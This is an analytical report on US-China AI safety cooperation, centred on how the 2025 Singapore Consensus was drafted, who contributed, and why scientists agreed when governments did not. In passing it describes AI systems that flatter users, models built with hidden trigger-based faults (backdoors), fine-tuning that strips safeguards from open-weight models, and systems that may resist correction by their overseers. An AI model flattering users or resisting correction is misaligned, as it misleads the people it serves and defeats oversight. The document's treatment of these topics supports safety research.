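The politics would be harder to copy. The American and Soviet governments had asked their weapons scientists to settle a technical dispute over a treaty they had already signed, and relations had improved since Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. China and the United States had no such treaty on AI in April 2025, and they were in a trade war. The size of a training run is also a less reliable guide to a model's danger than the size of an explosion is to its destructive power. DeepSeek had just shown how much a developer could achieve with relatively little computing power.

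### What both countries say they worry about

A joint project has to be low-risk, and both countries have to want it. Siddiqui and colleagues looked for shared concerns in 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, collected in April 2024. These included laws, technical standards, company white papers and papers announcing new models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country told its own people.

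The researchers read the documents in their original languages and marked 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American. They classified each passage by the risk or governance approach it discussed, using an adapted version of a scheme from Georgetown University. For each topic, two of them separately judged whether agreement between the countries was strong, moderate or weak, and settled any differences by discussion.

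The United States and China agreed strongly on two risks: users knowing too little about the AI systems they deal with, and systems not working reliably. Both also wanted to use AI to improve safety, for instance by finding weaknesses in software, and to consult companies, academics and other interested groups. Agreement was moderate on dangerous capabilities, bias, cybersecurity and several kinds of testing. It was weak on privacy, legal liability and controls on inputs such as data and computing power.

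The label "moderate" could cover large differences. American documents discussed biological and chemical weapons much more often than Chinese ones. A Chinese standards committee mentioned this risk in a 2024 safety standard but removed the mention from a later draft. American AI companies worried about models that are unusually good at persuading people, but the study found little sign of this concern in China.

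The most promising subjects are those that both papers favour. Reliability standards have strong agreement and minimal risk, and Siddiqui and colleagues recommend technical talks on them as a matter of commercial product safety. Both papers also support work on labels that identify AI-generated content. Verifying a training run looks less promising than it did on risk alone, because there was little agreement on controlling computing power. The study found some common ground on registering powerful models, since Chinese legal scholars had proposed thresholds similar to Biden's.

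Bucknall and colleagues consider tests for dangerous capabilities in sensitive fields harder to share, while Siddiqui and colleagues want the two governments to discuss them. These positions may be compatible, because Siddiqui and colleagues suggest starting with which dangers to test for and what results should cause alarm. Officials could discuss both without exchanging the questions in a biological weapons test.

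The study has two serious weaknesses. Much of the American evidence comes from Biden's order, which Trump revoked before the study came out. The researchers also did not calculate how often different readers would classify the same passage the same way, so it is hard to tell how much the results depend on the researchers' judgment. The two papers do not independently support each other, since Saad Siddiqui was a lead author of both.

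### The case against sharing

RAND gave interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as one reason to be wary of technical work with China. Researchers do this work largely to show that a system is safe enough for its purpose, but in a few cases their discoveries have led to more efficient designs. Those designs made models cheaper to build but no safer, and the savings are especially useful to Chinese developers who cannot buy enough advanced chips. Nobody could have reliably estimated *C* when that research began.

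This is a good reason to be careful with interpretability, but refusing to cooperate would not keep the discoveries from China if American researchers continued to publish them. The United States would have to restrict publication, which would also slow its own safety research.

Withholding a technique delays China's gains in safety as well as capability, which complicates RAND's argument that a lead of even a few months could matter. If Chinese researchers would have found the technique six months later, sharing it gives China six months of extra capability and six months of extra safety. Waiting is justified only if the capability matters more than the safety during those months, and faster progress would make both matter more.

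RAND's warning that safer AI may encourage more dangerous uses is harder to answer. If Sheehan's technique reduced the risk of each use by 25%, but Chinese organisations responded by using AI 50% more, the total risk would rise by 12.5%. Even a one-third increase in use would cancel the benefit.

How likely this is depends on whether safety concerns are holding them back. China's leaders were already promoting AI across the economy, so civilian use would probably have grown quickly anyway. Military commanders are more likely to be waiting for reliable systems, and a government could reasonably refuse to share the techniques that would help those commanders most.

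Sheehan adds that the United States could lose by refusing. American researchers lead in testing and safeguards, but Chinese researchers have been very inventive with much less computing power and may make the next advance. He also thinks that officials who know nothing about the other side's precautions will assume there are none, and race harder. In a serious technical conversation, they can often tell whether their counterparts have thought about a danger, even if they cannot confirm that anyone will act on it.

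Most of the subjects that RAND considers suitable for talks, such as risk management and red lines, would count as protocols in the analysis by Bucknall and colleagues, two of whom work at RAND. The disagreement is mainly about technical work such as verification. A government that avoids cooperating on verification as a precaution may later have to either trust instruments its rival designed or go without any way to check compliance with an agreement.

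## The Singapore Consensus of 2025: how it was drafted and what it says

The scientists who met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 had one day together, including about five hours of working sessions. That was too little time to write a research agenda of some 40 pages, so most of the text had to be written before they arrived.

### The meeting and the draft

Many machine-learning researchers were already in Singapore that week for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which drew about 8,500 people. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, opened the safety meeting a week before a general election. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, Teo (2025) asked the participants to "co-create a roadmap for global AI safety research". Participants at the first such conference, in December 2023, had drawn up 12 questions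 about the future of AI, and Teo now wanted to move to action.

The day began with a talk by Yoshua Bengio on the *International AI Safety Report*. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Programme for SCAI 2025* (2025) then scheduled 90 minutes on building safe systems, an hour for small groups, 90 minutes on assessing risks and an hour on controlling systems after release.

The eight members of the planning committee had written a consultation draft beforehand. Song and colleagues name 13 research agendas, surveys and guidelines that they used besides the *International AI Safety Report*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's safety institute each wrote one. Two had Chinese lead authors: a broad survey of AI alignment, and a review of trustworthy AI that Zhou Bowen co-wrote before he became director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The sources also included the US AI Safety Institute's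 January 2025 draft guidelines on the misuse of powerful models.

The committee sent its draft to all participants, who commented in writing and in person. After several rounds of changes, the organisers published the text on 8 May, 12 days after the meeting. Two of the eight planners came from Tsinghua University, but none of the five writing coordinators worked at a Chinese institution. Two coordinators were from IMDA, the Singaporean agency that organised the meeting, and the other three were at MIT or Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Chinese scientists may therefore have had more influence over the choice of topics than over the wording.

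The people named in the document are contributors who did not sign it, unlike the scientists at the IDAIS meetings, who signed their statements. The document records no votes, dissents or rejected proposals, so readers cannot tell how much anyone gave up to reach agreement.

Some of the priorities are the planners' own projects. One is Bengio's "Scientist AI", a proposed system without goals of its own that would check the actions of other systems. Another is research by Max Tegmark's group at MIT on how reliably weaker systems can oversee stronger ones. Stuart Russell helped devise assistance games, also on the list, in which an AI system has to work out what its user wants. Some overlap was unavoidable because the planners are leaders in the field, but it is a reason not to treat every item as the independent choice of a hundred people.

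### Who contributed

The document names 113 people. The table sorts them by the first employer listed for each.

| Country of employer | Universities | Companies | Non-profits and think tanks | Government bodies and public laboratories | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 14 | 19 | 1 | 45 |
| Singapore | 6 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 21 |
| China | 8 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 15 |
| Britain | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
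| Canada | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Other countries and international bodies | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 36 | 19 | 28 | 30 | 113 |

The table counts people by employer, not nationality, so HongJiang Zhang, a former chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, appears under Singapore because he listed an employer there. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but appears under the United States because Google owns it. A few non-profits work in several countries, so counting them differently could slightly change some national totals.

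Chinese institutions employed 15 of the contributors, a third as many as American institutions did. Eight of the 15 worked at Tsinghua. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI had two each, and the Beijing academy had one.

The list includes 11 people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and xAI, but nobody from a large Chinese AI company. Executives of Zhipu and ByteDance had signed the Beijing red lines a year earlier, but it is unclear whether the Singapore organisers invited them or any of their competitors.

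The absence of Chinese AI companies weakens the agreement, because companies decide when to release a model and hold the records of how people use it. Tsinghua professors could agree that developers ought to monitor their systems for misuse, but they could not speak for DeepSeek or Alibaba. Researchers from American companies could not speak for their employers either, since every contributor took part as an individual, but someone from OpenAI could at least warn the others that a proposal would not work inside a company.

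The only American official on the list, at any level of government, worked for New York City's technology office, and nobody gave the US AI Safety Institute as an employer. However, the contributor list may not include everyone who attended, so it does not prove by itself that the institute was absent. Singapore Conference on AI's *Participants of SCAI 2025* (2025) has 111 entries, two fewer than the number of people named in the document, so the two lists cannot match exactly.

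Juntao Dai, the Beijing academy's contributor, worked on the same text as employees of the leading American developers, although the academy had been on the Entity List for a month. The exemption for published research probably covered the discussions.

### Assessing risks

The drafters divided technical safety research into risk assessment, development and control. They borrowed the engineering principle of defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that one can fail without causing a disaster.

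The boundaries between these areas depend partly on what counts as the system. Suppose a company puts a filter in front of a chatbot to block questions about biological weapons. The filter is a form of control if the system is the chatbot alone, but designing it is development if the system includes the filter. The document uses this example but gives the wrong area numbers for the filter, possibly because the drafters had reordered the areas.

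Risk assessment means estimating how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. AI researchers are still bad at measuring either. Song and colleagues cite experiments in which simple changes to the design of tests of an AI system's values produced very different results. They want a proper metrology, or science of measurement, for AI, so that different laboratories testing the same model get the same answer.

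Imprecise tests also cost developers money, so even a company that cared only about profit would benefit from better measurement. Suppose a government requires new safeguards once a model can complete 50% of a set of simulated cyberattacks. If the test can be wrong by 20 percentage points in either direction, a careful developer has to add the safeguards at a score of 30%. If researchers reduce the error to five points, the developer can wait until 45%.

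Outside testers also need a way to examine a model without being able to steal it. The drafters propose "double-blind" testing, in which the tester cannot directly access the model's parameters and the developer cannot see exactly which tests the tester runs. For example, the developer could put the model on a sealed computer that accepts encrypted questions from the tester and releases only the scores. The drafters believe such secure testing is possible, but researchers still have to decide how much access each test requires, and engineers have to build a system that runs efficiently.

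A third problem is what to do about harms that have not yet happened. Acting early may waste effort on a danger that never appears, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. The International AI Safety Report calls this the "evidence dilemma". The Singapore Consensus calls for AI researchers to use methods from nuclear safety and aviation, such as event trees, which break an accident into steps, each with an estimated probability.

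In an invented example, there is a 10% chance each year that thieves steal a model, a 20% chance that they then remove its safeguards, and a 5% chance that they then use it in a serious attack. Multiplying the three gives a risk of 0.1% a year. Nobody could know these figures precisely, but the exercise would show a developer how much it could reduce the risk by improving its security, compared with making the safeguards harder to remove.

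### Building safer systems

The development area follows the usual sequence in safety engineering. Engineers specify how a system should behave, design it, and then verify that it meets the specification.

Specifying how an AI system should behave is hard even when it has only one user. For example, a chatbot trained to give answers that people approve of may end up flattering their opinions. Specifying good behaviour is harder still when people disagree about what the system should do. Song and colleagues call this a "fundamentally unsolvable problem" and suggest studying procedures that people already accept for settling disagreements, such as voting.

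The Singapore Consensus leaves open whose values an AI system should follow. The group's Chinese and American members could therefore support research on making models follow a specification without agreeing on what to specify. The same research can be used to make models follow any set of values. A technique that makes a model more reliably refuse to help with bomb-making could also make it more reliably refuse to criticise the Communist Party.

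One problem at the design stage is how to protect models whose weights anyone can download. A developer can train such a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo that training by training the model further. According to studies cited in the Singapore Consensus, a few dozen steps of training on harmful data are often enough. One approach is to change what the model learns initially, for instance by removing dangerous material from its original training data. The problem particularly concerns Chinese companies because several release the weights of their best models.

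Another approach is to build systems that are less general or less autonomous. A diagram in the document describes artificial general intelligence as a combination of high autonomy, generality and skill. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is extremely skilled but does only that job and does not act by itself. A self-driving car that drove better than any human would be skilled and autonomous, but people would be very unlikely to lose control of it because it could only drive. The Singapore Consensus proposes research on limiting each of the three qualities, so that developers can avoid combining all of them. This is probably the hardest proposal to reconcile with commercial competition, since companies are trying to build agents that have all three.

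Verification includes checking whether safety techniques work. Researchers can deliberately build a small model with a hidden fault, such as behaving badly only in response to a certain trigger, and ask another team to find the fault. They call these "model organisms", by analogy with laboratory mice that scientists give a disease to test a treatment. The document cites a survey that found too little work of this kind. This work would also suit laboratories in rival countries fairly well, because they could use a small purpose-built model without opening up a commercial one.

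### Controlling systems in use

Control covers monitoring a system in use, intervening when it misbehaves, and preparing society for failures that still occur.

A company that monitors its users for misuse has to avoid accusing too many innocent people. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's one million users are trying to do something dangerous. A monitor that catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 10,089 people, of whom fewer than one in a hundred are guilty. Some of the others will be safety researchers testing the system. The Singapore Consensus calls for monitors that make far fewer such mistakes.

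Switching a system off can also be complicated, because its parts may be running on many computers or it may be doing something that cannot stop abruptly, such as driving a car. In that second case, a simpler backup has to take over. In the longer term, the drafters want methods for controlling systems that are more capable than their supervisors and may resist correction. Many of these methods use weaker but more trusted AI systems to help people check the stronger ones. Nobody yet knows whether they would work on a system far more capable than any human.

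Other research in this area extends beyond individual systems. It includes marking AI-generated pictures and text so people can identify them, recording what autonomous agents do, and strengthening hospitals, banks and other services against attacks that use AI.

### What the text leaves out

The drafters mostly left out AI policy and narrow systems, such as a program that only reads X-rays or guides a missile. They acknowledged that technical solutions alone would not make AI safe.

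Song and colleagues call for faster investment in safety research but do not say how much or who should pay. Several of the planners had been more specific at Ditchley, where they asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

The scientists in Beijing had proposed five red lines for governments to enforce, but the Singapore document lists technical "red lines" among the things researchers still need to develop.

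The agreement is a form of coordination rather than collaboration, so it does not require anyone to work together. It also sets no deadlines and assigns no tasks to laboratories.

### Areas of mutual interest

The part of the document that bears most directly on rivals is its discussion of "areas of mutual interest". Song and colleagues define these as research and information that developers would want to share widely out of self-interest, even with competitors. In the introduction they mention verification mechanisms, standards for managing risk, and risk evaluations. Later they single out four examples:

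- thresholds at which a risk requires action
- some research on dangerous capabilities, including warnings about newly discovered ones
- records of serious incidents and the systems for collecting them
- assessments of how well companies' risk-management frameworks work

All four come from the sections on risk assessment and control, and none from the section on development. This is understandable, because a better way to build AI systems is more likely to give its owner a commercial advantage.

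Max Tegmark argued more bluntly that companies can share their safety concerns without sharing their "secret sauce", and that rival governments do not want "nuclear blow-ups" in each other's countries (Davies, 2025, *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*). A highlighted quotation in the article attributes the nuclear remark to Xue Lan, but the main text attributes it to Tegmark, so the remark is not good evidence of a Chinese view.

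The Singapore Consensus compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share information about safety. The comparison works well for some accidents. If a fault in one company's AI agent let criminals into bank accounts, its competitors would want to know whether their own agents had the same fault. All of them would also suffer if customers stopped trusting agents.

But aviation has institutions that AI lacks. Song and colleagues describe aircraft manufacturers as sharing accident data voluntarily, but much of what manufacturers learn from crashes comes from official investigations. The international convention on civil aviation requires the country where an airliner crashes to arrange an investigation, and allows the country where the aircraft was made to take part. A crash is also hard to hide, whereas an AI company may be the only one that knows its model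 has done something dangerous. And learning why a rival's wing cracked does not usually give an aircraft manufacturer a military advantage.

Song and colleagues also claim that no country benefits from AI incidents, because they would harm everyone. That is true of an engineered pandemic, but less obviously so of smaller failures. If a Chinese chatbot gave patients in Chengdu bad medical advice, Americans would suffer no direct harm, and an American competitor might win customers elsewhere. Countries therefore have the strongest reason to share information about dangers that can cross borders.

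The document cites the study by Bucknall and colleagues for its list of subjects that rivals can share. The study supports two of the three subjects in the introduction, verification mechanisms and standards for managing risk, but Bucknall and colleagues considered the third, evaluations, harder to share.

Bucknall and colleagues did make exceptions for tests that reveal few secrets, such as tests for bias, and for basic research on what makes a test reliable. On its own, the introduction to the Singapore document could easily give the impression that they had recommended sharing risk evaluations in general, but the document's later section on dangerous capabilities warns that methods for drawing such capabilities out of a model could be sensitive.

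Suppose a Chinese laboratory discovers that a new model can break into software that many hospitals use. It would be in both countries' interest for the laboratory to warn American researchers which software is vulnerable, so they could help the hospitals repair it. The laboratory could withhold the questions that led the model to find the weakness, since those would help an attacker. But China's espionage law might make even the warning difficult to send.

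The citation has a more basic limitation, because Bucknall and colleagues assessed only the risks of cooperation. The Singapore document's claim that developers would find it in their own interest to share also depends on the benefits. Bengio, Saad Siddiqui, Sören Mindermann, Fazl Barez and Robert Trager also worked on both texts. The study gives a detailed argument for mutual interest but does not independently confirm it.

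"Verification" also has different meanings in the two texts. Bucknall and colleagues use it for any technical check on a claim about AI. In the development section of the Singapore document, it means checking that a system meets its specification. Hardware that could help countries monitor an international agreement appears in the control section. Someone who looked up "verification" in the Singapore text to find work that rivals could share would mostly find other topics, such as how models reason.

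### Agreement on topics and agreement on rank

The Singapore Consensus does not rank its research topics or divide a budget among them, although its title includes the word "priorities" and *Strengthening global AI Safety*, by IMDA officials, calls it a "globally aligned research roadmap". The Singapore Conference on AI claims "substantial consensus" on which areas of research are important. The order of the document's sections means little, since risk assessment comes before development in the text but the meeting discussed development first.

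The drafters occasionally say what they think matters most. They call forecasting AI's effects on society one of the central goals of risk assessment, and they consider research with model organisms neglected. These remarks are too few to help a funder choose between, for example, better tests for cyberattacks and better ways to identify fake videos.

Two scientists can agree that ten topics all deserve research and still disagree about which projects to fund if there is only enough money for two. One may think loss of control is the most urgent danger, while the other ranks it last and wants to start with unreliable medical chatbots.

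For example, the contributors did not have to agree on how likely loss of control was. The document quotes the *International AI Safety Report*'s finding that some experts consider it implausible within the next several years, while others consider it likely. The drafters argue that this disagreement is a reason for more research. Sceptics and pessimists can both accept that argument, since each side expects the research to support its view.

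The drafting method also made a long list likely. Song and colleagues tried to include research suggestions from universities, companies and civil society, and adding a topic is usually easier than rejecting a colleague's. The agreement would be stronger evidence of shared judgment if the contributors had rejected some well-known proposals together.

Some of the topics could also divide the countries that agreed to them. One is preventing unwanted distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of doing this. The document acknowledges that distillation is useful, and gives work by DeepSeek as an example, but it also calls for methods to detect and block it. Such methods would clearly benefit American companies but might hurt a Chinese company trying to catch up.

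Another is tracking AI chips. The document calls for ways to monitor where the hardware goes, "both legal and illegal". It does not mention American export controls, but the same methods could help Washington find chips smuggled into China. A Chinese scientist and an American official could both support the research but want opposite things from the results. The scientist could support it because it might help verify an international agreement, and the official because it would help enforce the chip controls.

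The list can still be useful. A Chinese researcher could cite it to persuade a university that a subject was internationally respectable, and an American could use it to find problems that colleagues in China also took seriously. Before the meeting, neither had a list this technically detailed with contributors from both countries. The meeting's organisers described the list as a living document, and scientists revised it in 2026.

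The relative importance of the priorities was still an open question after publication. Concordia AI and the Safe AI Forum, whose staff were among the contributors, organised a workshop on the document with the Singapore AI Safety Hub, supported by IMDA. Their invitation, *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, opened with the question "which safety priorities matter most?"

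## Why researchers could agree when governments did not

The scientists' list of research topics was unranked, but the American and Chinese governments had not managed to write even that much together. The scientists had several advantages over the diplomats, many of which Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) had described in advance in *International AI safety dialogues*. Drawing on the history of the Pugwash conferences and on handbooks of unofficial diplomacy, they recommended that organisers of meetings between American and Chinese experts choose a neutral location, invite participants who did not represent governments, and hold technical discussions. They also suggested inviting people from other countries.

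They published this advice 18 months before the Singapore meeting, so they could not have fitted it to the result. But Fynn Heide later co-founded the Safe AI Forum and contributed to the Singapore Consensus, and other organisers may also have read the advice. The meeting's success shows that this kind of event can work, but not which features mattered.

### A host with its own reasons

If the host is on good terms with both countries, scientists can attend without seeming to take a side. Guest and colleagues gave Singapore and Switzerland as examples. Teo, the minister who opened the April meeting, told participants that Singapore had worked with the United States to align their approaches to AI governance. It had also discussed AI safety with China in an official dialogue the year before.

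In Singapore, the host chose the subject and helped write the text, and people from nine other countries took part, which made the day look less like a contest between the United States and China. Only the two delegations took part in the government talks of May 2024. Those talks were held in Geneva and produced no agreement, so a neutral location explains little by itself.

Who pays for a conference also matters. According to Guest and colleagues, the Pugwash conferences seem to have lost credibility in the United States because much of their funding came from Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans thought biased towards communism. The Johnson administration avoided Pugwash because it feared political attacks for dealing with communists. A conference run by Singapore's government would have been harder for critics to dismiss as a front for Beijing or Washington.

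Singapore had its own reasons to host. Teo said in April 2025 that the country might not make the most advanced chips or models, but could choose to give governance as much priority as adoption. A year later, Teo (2026) explained in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* that Singapore cannot outspend the largest countries, so it hopes to attract companies and researchers by being a place where people can trust AI. She also worried that small countries may come to rely on foreign systems they cannot fully inspect. Better public testing methods would help them check those systems.

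Singapore could also gain influence. It chairs the AI governance working group of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, and its officials wrote in *Strengthening global AI Safety* that the Consensus could give the region a common language for research and regulation. Teo (2026) noted in *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the United Nations Office* that Singapore also convenes the Forum of Small States, a group of about 108 members at the United Nations. These are a government's own accounts of its motives, but they are believable because they describe self-interest.

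Max Tegmark, one of the planners, credited Singapore with a more modest role. He told Davies that the Paris summit had left a "misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety", and that Singapore had been clever to say there was an agreement. On this account, the scientists already agreed, and Singapore gave them an occasion to put their agreement in writing. The IDAIS meetings support his account, because the scientists agreed on their red lines in Beijing, without a neutral host.

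### People who spoke for themselves

The officials in Geneva had to defend their governments' positions. Song and colleagues write that the contributors in Singapore gave their views "in their individual capacities", so a scientist could accept a sentence without committing a ministry or an employer to it. Speaking as individuals also protects trust after the meeting. Guest and colleagues warn that relationships can suffer when a participant's organisation acts inconsistently with what the participant said. People who understand that a Tsinghua professor does not decide Chinese policy are less likely to feel deceived when that policy disappoints them.

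The Chinese contributors probably had less of this freedom. Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants in such dialogues to have closer government ties than American participants, which might limit what the Chinese participants could say. The Soviet members of Pugwash were in a similar position. But the Singapore text rarely required anyone to contradict Beijing, which had already accepted at the Bletchley summit that people might lose control of advanced AI.

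Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* argues that neither the US nor the Chinese government has an institution that combines the ability to test models, authority over national security, knowledge of industrial policy and access to the top leaders. Officials need all of these to negotiate promises that both countries could enforce. Scientists can decide what deserves study with technical knowledge alone.

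### A technical text without secrets or obligations

Guest and colleagues wanted technical problems on the agenda because they often have clearer right answers than political ones. They also suggested avoiding military uses of AI, because people tend to think of national security as a contest that one side must lose. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) adds that scientists are more comfortable than political leaders with expressing uncertainty. Scientists who disagree about whether a test measures deception can agree to study the test, an easier next step than any open to officials who disagree about export controls.

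Yoshua Bengio described the result in Singapore as "global convergence around the technical challenges in AI safety", according to The Star's *Researchers reboot push for AI safety after Paris summit bust* (2025). But technical subjects are not always politically neutral. Chatham House warns that political interests have influenced proposals for technical standards, and that policymakers can use "independent" experts for their own ends. The international network of AI safety institutes also dealt with technical questions, yet it began without China.

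The Singapore text contained nothing secret, which made it safer for institutions to let their staff take part. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that participants in unofficial dialogues could spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or accidentally reveal capabilities. The Singapore planners largely avoided both dangers by drafting from published research agendas. Using public material was probably essential for the contributor from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which was on the US Entity List.

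The text also imposed no obligations, so nobody had to delay a model or spend money. That removed one reason to refuse, but it cannot explain the agreement by itself. A government's signature has political meaning even if it creates no legal duty, and the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration although it was also voluntary.

### Familiar sources, people and evidence

The planners had drawn on agendas that many researchers already knew, so the participants could spend their one day correcting a draft instead of writing one from scratch. Researchers also use terms such as "verification" and "alignment" in incompatible ways. Song and colleagues avoided an argument over definitions by stating only how their document would use each term, and they made "no claims whatsoever" that their definitions were better than others. This probably helped more by saving time than by changing anyone's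 mind.

Many of the participants had already met through IDAIS and other dialogues. In October 2019 the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began a dialogue on AI. They have held 12 meetings with funding from private foundations, according to China Focus. In August 2024 the two institutions published a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. Concordia AI counts 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*.

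People who know each other can speak more frankly and continue a difficult conversation over dinner. Guest and colleagues believe such contact helped the Pugwash scientists. But a long series of dialogues is not necessary for agreement, since the scientists at Ditchley agreed on much more demanding measures at the first IDAIS meeting.

Personal ties better explain why the scientists were still meeting in 2025. China Focus compares AI with climate change, where US-China cooperation depended heavily on support from the two presidents and shrank when Trump withdrew his support in his first term. AI researchers could still rely on universities, foundations and personal contacts.

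The *International AI Safety Report* also gave researchers a shared account of AI's dangers. China Focus argues that as the two countries' AI systems become equally capable, they face more of the same technical risks, which makes shared knowledge of those risks more valuable. However, DeepSeek's progress made many in Washington more anxious about the rivalry. Both governments had nominated experts to the report's advisory panel, but this did not lead them to agree in Paris. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, says that the summit relegated discussion of the report to a back room.

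### The reaction to Paris

According to RUSI, organisations that wanted to present new security threats or company safety plans in Paris had to arrange their own sessions in hotels. Many safety researchers left disappointed. In the interview that The Star published, Tegmark said the mood in Singapore "was exactly the opposite of Paris" and that several people told him they had "gotten their mojo back".

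This disappointment gave the contributors a reason to produce and publicise an agreement, which is also a reason to treat their enthusiasm with some caution. Tegmark, who helped organise the meeting, is president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks. The IDAIS scientists had issued three statements before the Paris summit, so the reaction to Paris may explain the timing and tone of the Singapore agreement but not why agreement was possible.

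### Comparing the cases

The table compares the Singapore meeting with the Geneva talks, the network of safety institutes at its launch, the Paris declaration and the first three IDAIS statements. "Partly" covers different situations. For example, Geneva was neutral ground, but no third country took part in the talks. France had its own reasons to hold a summit, mainly to attract investment, but it is an American ally.

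| Condition | Singapore | Geneva | Institutes' network | Paris | IDAIS | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host on good terms with both countries and with its own reasons | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Not always | Helpful |
| Participants speak as individuals | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Close to necessary |
| Only technical questions | Yes | No | Mostly | No | No | Helpful |
| Public text with no secrets | Yes | No joint text | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Probably necessary |
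| No obligations | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Probably necessary |
| Draft based on familiar literature | Yes | No joint text | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Helpful |
| Acquaintance from earlier dialogues | Yes | Little | Not with China | Partly | After the first meeting | Helpful |
| Shared scientific report on risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Only in Venice | Helpful |
| Wish to restore attention to risk after Paris | Yes | No | No | No | No | Incidental |
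| Did Americans and Chinese agree on a text? | Yes | No | China absent | No, only China signed | Yes | |

The explanation that best fits the results is that the researchers spoke as individuals. In these five cases, Americans and Chinese agreed on a text only when the participants did not represent their governments. Two other cases weaken the pattern, because the governments themselves agreed on the Bletchley Declaration and on human control of nuclear weapons. But the Bletchley text was very general, and the nuclear statement was a single sentence. Speaking as individuals therefore seems to matter most for a long, detailed text when political leaders are not pushing for one.

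The table gives less support to the other two conditions rated necessary. Keeping secrets out of the text matters mainly because of the export rules and the fear of leaks. None of the five cases imposed serious obligations, so the comparison cannot show what would have happened if one had. Nobody asked the contributors to accept a text that required their laboratories to stop a project, and they might well have refused.

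Five cases are far too few to settle the matter, since nine conditions that can each be present or absent have 512 possible combinations, and these cases show at most five. The two successes are not independent, because many of the same people took part in both. The network is an especially weak comparison because China was not there. People who speak as individuals have also usually chosen to come, so the table cannot separate the effect of being free to speak from the effect of being willing to take part.

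### Haas and epistemic communities

Political scientists have a theory about how experts help governments cooperate. Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject, defined an "epistemic community" as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Its members share four things:

- values that give them a reason to act
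- beliefs about what causes the problems they study
- standards for judging whether a claim is valid
- a common effort to influence policy

Haas distinguishes an epistemic community from an interest group by how its members respond to evidence. If new findings undermined their beliefs about causes, they would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would carry on. A profession also differs, because its members may share knowledge without sharing political aims. Economists as a whole are a profession, but a group of Keynesian economists working for particular policies could be an epistemic community.

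The Singapore contributors fit this definition only partly. They shared a wish to make AI safer and much technical knowledge, but they did not have to agree on how likely people were to lose control of AI. Their standards for judging claims were also unsettled, since their document calls for a better science of measurement. They left policy out of the text, although they hoped it would inform policymakers. The IDAIS signatories fit better because they asked governments for specific measures. Since most of the Singapore planners had signed IDAIS statements, the meeting can be seen as the work of a small epistemic community that brought a wider group of researchers together around a less political text.

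The theory helps explain how experts in rival countries can come to see a problem in the same way, but it focuses more on what governments do with their advice. Haas argues that leaders turn to experts when they are uncertain, often after a crisis or shock. Experts can then explain what causes the problem and what different policies might do, and sometimes change a government's view of its own interests. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) found that an American epistemic community played a key part in creating the shared ideas behind nuclear arms control. There had been no nuclear war to learn from, so leaders relied on the experts' theories and models.

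Tegmark hopes for something similar with AI. He said that Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan had taken nuclear winter seriously without living through one, and that "nerd research" was the easiest way to create political will.

Haas cautions that the international distribution of power still strongly affects how far governments follow expert advice, and that leaders may consult experts only to justify a decision or share the blame for it. In the same journal issue, a study of British and American economists found that experts could agree only on subjects removed from everyday politics. In April 2025, technical AI safety research was further from everyday politics than chip exports were.

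Experts also had weak links to officials in Washington. According to China Focus, the Americans who attend unofficial dialogues and those who brief Congress on AI strategy work in largely separate professional circles. Chinese researchers are closer to their government.

The evidence for the theory is also limited. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most research had focused narrowly on groups of scientists and on single cases. If scholars mainly choose cases where experts seem to have mattered, they will learn little about how often governments ignore experts.

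### How much the agreement proves

The Singapore contributors did not have to give up anything to agree, so their agreement does not show that either country would accept a disadvantage for the sake of safety. They did take some professional risk, though. Guest and colleagues warn that outsiders may accuse participants of dealing improperly with an adversary, which could damage their careers. The text is still useful evidence of what these scientists considered worth studying, since they could have stayed away or objected.

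A statement can also change what others expect even if making it requires no sacrifice. Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to run a safety test that costs $2 million. The lower risk of disaster would be worth $5 million to each company if both ran the test, but nothing if only one did, because the other's system could still cause the disaster. A company should run the test if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to do so, since 40% of $5 million is $2 million. A public agreement that raised its estimate from 35% to 45% would lead it to run the test.

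Guest and colleagues suggested publishing a summary after each dialogue to address this kind of problem. The summary could let people in both countries know that experts on the other side were worried too, so that neither side neglected safety because it assumed the other would. But the Singapore document probably changed those assumptions only slightly, because a professor's opinion is weak evidence of what a company will do.

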